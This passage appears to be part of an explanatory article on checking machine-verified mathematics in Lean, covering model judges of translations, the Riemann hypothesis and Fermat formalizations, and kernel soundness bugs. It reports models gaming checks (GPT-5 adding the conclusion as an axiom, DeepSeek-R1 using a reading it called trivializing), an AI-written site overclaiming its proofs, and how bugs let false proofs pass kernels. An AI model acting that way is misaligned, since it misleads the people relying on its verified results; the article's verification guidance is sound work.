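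DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the file. Its errors were in the first stage, where the comparison can't detect them. One problem has a premise about the place where someone won and a conclusion about the event they won, with no rule connecting the two. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that reading the premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial", but used that reading anyway, proved the theorem and answered "true". GPT-5 kept the premise about the place and failed to derive the conclusion. It then added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain".

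In a one-stage run on another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and answered "true" when the right answer was "false". The model judge missed the mistranslation, although DeepSeek-R1 had mentioned it in its written reasoning.

Splitting the task into two stages made the answers less reliable. On the larger set of problems, GPT-5's "true" and "false" answers were right 94% of the time with one stage and 71% with two. Separate stages can help only if something enforces the separation. Comparator could do that by allowing only the axioms from the first stage, which would stop GPT-5 from adding axioms later but would not prevent DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations.

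### Judging one's own translation

Self-preference bias and shared error are reasons to doubt a model's rating of its own translation. None of these experiments compared how a judge rates its own translation with how it rates an equally good one by another model, so the size of either effect is unknown.

GPT-5.2 judged its own agent's translations, but the available evidence is fairly reassuring. Gemini was at least as lenient with them as GPT-5.2 was. Across all systems, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so requiring Gemini's approval as well removed only 17. Claude Sonnet 5 was a tougher check on the agent's work, but it still accepted 120 of the 131 translations that the other two judges had accepted and agreed with 54 of the 64 rejections it graded.

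Agreement between judges means little if one of them accepts almost everything. *FormalScience* (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini and a small Qwen model judge the same Lean translations on logical preservation, mathematical consistency and formal quality, three aspects that *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) also scores separately. Their verdicts correlated weakly, at 0.28 to 0.37. For the two best translators, more than 95% of the disagreements were cases that GPT-4.1-mini accepted and Qwen rejected. The paper treats the translations that Qwen accepted as a high-confidence set because GPT-4.1-mini nearly always agreed, but a judge that lenient would agree with almost any acceptance.

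Asking a model for the exact mistakes, rather than a score, gives an author something to check. Feng and colleagues had eight models match each phrase of a written statement to the corresponding Lean code and mark the mismatches. GPT-6 Astra was the best at finding defects, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty translations. The rate was roughly 70% when there was a single defect and 4.5% when there were two or more. So an author who fixes everything such a model reports will often need to have the new version checked again.

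## How to check a machine-checked result, with the Riemann hypothesis as the example

Faithfulness scores help to sort thousands of translations, but anyone who wants to rely on one important theorem should check its certificate directly. Kevin Buzzard's November post on Xena gives four questions for doing this. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim?
2. Does the code compile?
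3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Eight days later, Alpöge released his Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof met all four criteria.

An evaluator needs all four because each catches mistakes or tricks that the others miss. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, presents seven tiny Lean files that all build successfully. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, one calls 1 a prime number, and one is honest. These are the tricks behind the other six:

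| Files | Trick | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A misleading definition or type | Reading the statement and its definitions |
| 2 | An extra axiom or a placeholder for a proof | The list of axioms |
| 1 | A proof that skips the kernel | Running the proof through a kernel again |

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

For this question, someone has to read the Lean statement. The one for the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib. With its conditions reordered, it is:

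```
∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
  riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The formula for the trivial zeros has n + 1 because Lean's ℕ starts at 0. The zeta function is undefined at s = 1, but Lean assigns it a value there, so the condition s ≠ 1 excludes that point.

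Considering what a typing error would change helps check the statement. Without the minus sign, the statement would be false, because −2 would be a counterexample. With −2 * n, it would also exclude s = 0, which is harmless because ζ(0) is −1/2, not 0.

The reader also has to trust that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function, but can check this without following its construction. Mathlib has proofs that `riemannZeta` equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, so `riemannZeta` must be the zeta function. Proofs that a definition has properties only the intended object could have are the best evidence that the definition is right.

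The archive's main file has four more theorems, which extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people often use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much broader families of functions. A headline that uses the term without qualification therefore overstates what these theorems prove.

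Overclaiming of this kind is common even when the Lean code is sound. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an AI-written website's review of its own 26 Lean files, using Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. The review listed another 20 possible problems for later. In most of those 20, a file proved something about its own definition, while the page discussed what that definition was meant to represent.

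### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project runs all its tactics and produces a complete proof for the kernel to check. This rules out missing files and steps that don't work. Compiling also runs a stranger's program, which could in theory delete the evaluator's files. Buzzard therefore compiles AI-generated code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine.

Compiling a proof can take a lot of memory. In August 2026 Claude finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, after eleven days of largely autonomous work. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and they lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

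Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a clean build on such a machine takes 5 hours and 52 minutes. Some of that time comes from how Claude's agents worked. They proved each of the 29,511 theorems in isolation, and about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of code elsewhere in the project. About 11,700 files set their own limits on computation, some of them 2,000 times Lean's default. The code is also fragile. When the team moved it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs, so anyone who reports that a project compiles should name the Lean version.

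The Fermat project also shows why someone has to compile everything together. The agents' platform, Prove2Me, checked each theorem's proof against only the statements of the theorems it cited. In principle, theorem A could cite B while B cited A, and both would compile separately without either being proved. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved on August 17, one agent's update therefore described it as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check." The team recompiled every theorem outside the platform the next morning and compiled the whole project together the day after.

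Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules (files of Lean code) compiled without errors on the day of the release. Dozens of other people also reported compiling them. Maier adds that one build ran in a sandbox with no network access and produced exactly the same proof data as the original.

A successful build is still weak evidence that a theorem is true. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 putting blue check marks beside a nonsensical short proof. The cause was a bug in how Lean cuts up text, not in its kernel. Alpöge's archive uses the same version of Lean, so its clean build alone would not have been enough evidence.

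### Does the code prove that statement?

A theorem can have the right name and prove something else. This file compiles and needs no axioms:

```
namespace Zeta
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
end Zeta
```

The second line gives the name "Riemann hypothesis" to a trivial statement, so the third line only appears to prove the hypothesis. This is easy to spot in four lines, but in 17 million the false definition could be anywhere, or somebody could have altered the copy of Mathlib that comes with the project.

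To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the five statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. The tool comparator and a mode of the newer proof checker con-leche then compared these statements, and the definitions they use, with those in the archive. Both checks confirmed that the archive proves Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones, and they matched byte for byte.

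A match is only as reliable as the challenge file, as OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture showed. A reader can check the challenge file for the Riemann hypothesis in a few minutes.

The next step is to check what the proof assumes. For all five theorems, `#print axioms` lists only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out `sorry` and added axioms, but not false hypotheses in the statement itself.

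This command should be run on the theorem itself, because a wider check can list axioms that the theorem doesn't use. Sutherland found 15 axioms in the whole environment, all from Lean's core, although the theorems use only three. Artificial Wasteland warns that the newer command `lake check` lists the axioms for everything it examines. That command printed all three standard axioms even for a project whose only theorem used none. A theorem's list can also change between versions of Lean. One short proof about remainders used two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in 4.36.0, although nobody had edited it. The change doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, but it matters for any claim that a theorem avoids the axiom of choice.

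### The kernel bug of summer 2026

The last question is whether the kernel should have accepted the proof. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that was produced with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is always false.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to nested types. A programmer can define a tree, for example, as a node with a list of smaller trees. For such a type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that is easier to handle. But if one of the type's parameters played no part in its contents, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it. An attacker could hide an invalid expression there and use it to derive a contradiction. Lean's front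 end would normally have caught the expression, so the attacker needed a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

The false proof had also passed nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but the copy Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that made it accept that expression. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Another explanation, from Joachim Breitner, who also works on Lean, is that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

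Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, saw the episode as a reason to doubt second checkers, comparing them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down along with the first. As of July 30, Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem reported several. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

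Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a later bug, fixed in August, for which nanoda also accepted the false proof. The developers believe that lean4lean, a third checker, did not have this bug. But lean4lean did have the Collatz bug, because its code for such types was ported from the official kernel. Independent kernels therefore help most when their authors haven't copied each other's code, since each new design makes it harder for a false proof to pass every kernel.

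No one seems to have found a proof that secretly exploited such a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. But guarding against this now takes so little effort that there is little reason to skip the check.

### Is the proof valid?

Lean can export a finished proof as a list of definitions and logical steps. The export is data and contains no program to run, so a kernel can check it on a clean machine, where malicious code in the original files can't interfere.

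Checking with comparator defeats some attacks but not others. To exploit a bug that Patrick Hulin found in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker had to run malicious code in the same process as the kernel. Comparator works on an export, so checking with it was safe from this bug, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The Collatz bug was worse, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that an attacker could exploit it even when the evaluator used comparator, because the invalid expression was part of the proof data.

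Alpöge's proof takes up about 62 gigabytes when exported. By the evening of the release, Sutherland had these results:

| Kernel | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own | Every module | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | The full export | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Every module | Accepted all, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
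| con-leche | The full export | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |

The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof.

Con-leche comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes like the Collatz bug, but not faults in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. One weakness is that the proof of con-leche's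 consistency was checked with Lean's official kernel, whose bugs were the reason for writing con-leche.

Claude helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote one of its checkers, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks. This would be a serious conflict of interest if the verdict depended on Claude's judgement, but a kernel follows fixed rules whoever starts it. Dozens of people also built the same export, and Claude did not write the checkers nanoda and lean4lean.

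One claim in the certification went beyond the evidence. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote on November 21 that Lean's official kernel had checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that on the morning of November 22, that kernel's runs on the full export still had no verdict. The communities may have meant the check of every module, or a run by somebody else. The gap was small because other kernels had already accepted the export.

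The shortened proof of November 25 has the same five theorems in 794 modules. The next day, Rubinstein checked it with `lake comparator --paranoid`, which compares the statements and then runs all six kernels that come with Lean on the proof. All six accepted it, taking five hours in total. Rubinstein's computers didn't allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with a sandbox.

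The six kernels represent roughly three separate designs, so they provide fewer than six independent checks, though still strong evidence. Two are versions of Lean's own kernel, one with extra protection against memory errors. Lean4lean follows the official design closely, and con-ron is a translation of con-leche. Evaluators should also name the kernels they used, because nanoda is only an optional part of comparator, according to Reservoir's *Comparator*.

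Lean's logic could be inconsistent even if every kernel implements it perfectly. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino and Bresolin, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the usual axioms of set theory are consistent with the existence of infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" sizes of infinity. Set theorists routinely work with much stronger assumptions.

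For the Riemann hypothesis, consistency is enough. The hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which limits the sum of the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040:

σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. If the hypothesis were false, σ(n) would exceed this limit for some n, and a finite calculation would reveal it. Lean could verify that calculation, and there would then be Lean proofs of both the hypothesis and its negation. So if Lean's logic is consistent, the Riemann hypothesis is true.

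Sutherland published the export, so anyone with a computer that has enough memory can repeat the check without compiling the archive. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes. But de Moura writes that people are proposing Lean libraries of more than a billion lines, and that the current way of running external kernels won't work at that size.

### When the statement is harder to read

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, despite the length of the proof, because its statement is short and experts had already vetted it. The evaluator has more to check when a formal statement depends on new definitions. Formal statements of the Hodge conjecture or the classification of finite simple groups depend on thousands of lines of them, and many of OpenAI's 722 papers introduce their own.

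The evaluator first lists every definition on which the theorem's statement depends. To do this, they look up each term in the statement, then each term in those definitions, stopping at anything defined in Lean's core or Mathlib. They can leave out of this list any definition that appears only in the proof, which often excludes most of the code. For the Riemann hypothesis, the list contains nothing outside Lean and Mathlib.

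Each new definition then needs tests on known examples. Suppose a project defines prime numbers like this:

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p
```

According to this definition, p is prime if its only divisors are 1 and p. It gives the right answer for 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but it also counts 1 as prime. Tests should therefore include the smallest and most degenerate cases, such as 0, 1, the empty set and the group with one element. They should also include things the definition must exclude, because a definition that is too broad passes every test that uses only genuine examples.

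A wrong definition can still pass a few tests, so the evaluator should, if possible, look for a theorem that only the intended object could satisfy, like the two facts about the zeta function.

To look for a vacuous theorem, the evaluator can keep the hypotheses and replace the conclusion with `False`. If a theorem assumes that p is prime and that 4 divides p, the test is whether Lean can prove this:

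```
example (p : ℕ) (hp : IsPrime p) (h4 : 4 ∣ p) : False
```

A prover can derive a contradiction from these hypotheses. Since 4 divides p, the definition forces p to be 4, but 4 also has the divisor 2, which the definition does not allow. So no number satisfies both hypotheses, and the original theorem is vacuous. If a prover finds no contradiction, that is only weak evidence that a theorem's hypotheses are consistent, because a contradiction may be hard to find. An example that satisfies all the hypotheses proves that they are consistent.

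The evaluator should then match each headline claim with a named Lean theorem. Here are some claims that a reader might take from the two large proofs:

| Claim | What the Lean code proves |
|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis | Mathlib's own statement of it |
| The generalized Riemann hypothesis | The version for Dirichlet L-functions |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Mathlib's own statement of it |
| Ribet's theorem, a major step towards Fermat's | A restricted version that is enough for Fermat's |

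The code derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the restricted version of Ribet's theorem, so the restriction does not weaken that proof. It does matter to someone who wants to use Ribet's theorem for another purpose. Anthropic handles this well by including a guide to how strong each named result is and warning in the documentation that none "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem."

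If there is also a written proof, the evaluator lists its lemmas separately and records whether Lean has the same statement, a weaker one or none for each. Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, for example, would be listed as weaker because Lean uses m + 5 derivatives and the paper uses m + 4. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* is a good model for a longer list. It links 107 Lean declarations to the steps they represent and marks which ones its authors checked individually.

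This work takes much longer than running a kernel, and for many papers it won't be worth doing in full. An evaluator with little time should start by matching the main claim to a theorem, which takes only a few minutes when the definitions are familiar.

### Reporting what a certificate establishes

"Verified in Lean" leaves out almost everything a reader needs to know. A report on Alpöge's original archive could instead read:

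The theorem `riemannHypothesis` in Levent Alpöge's Lean archive of November 20, 2026 proves Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory have read the statement and its definitions and agree that they have the usual meaning. All 175,187 modules compile under Lean 4.33.1. Con-leche and comparator matched the theorem with a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. The proof uses no axioms except `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Lean's kernel and lean4lean accepted every module, and nanoda and con-leche accepted the full export. These checks would be misleading only if the experts misread the statement, Lean's logic is inconsistent, or all these kernels accepted an invalid proof. Four further theorems cover Dirichlet L-functions but no broader family. The checks do not confirm any written explanation of the proof.

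The evaluator should also give the exported file's hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, so that others can confirm they are checking the same proof.

For OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture, the report should begin with what the Lean code does and does not cover: "The Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 but does not state the paper's main theorem, Lech's conjecture, which still depends on the written proof."
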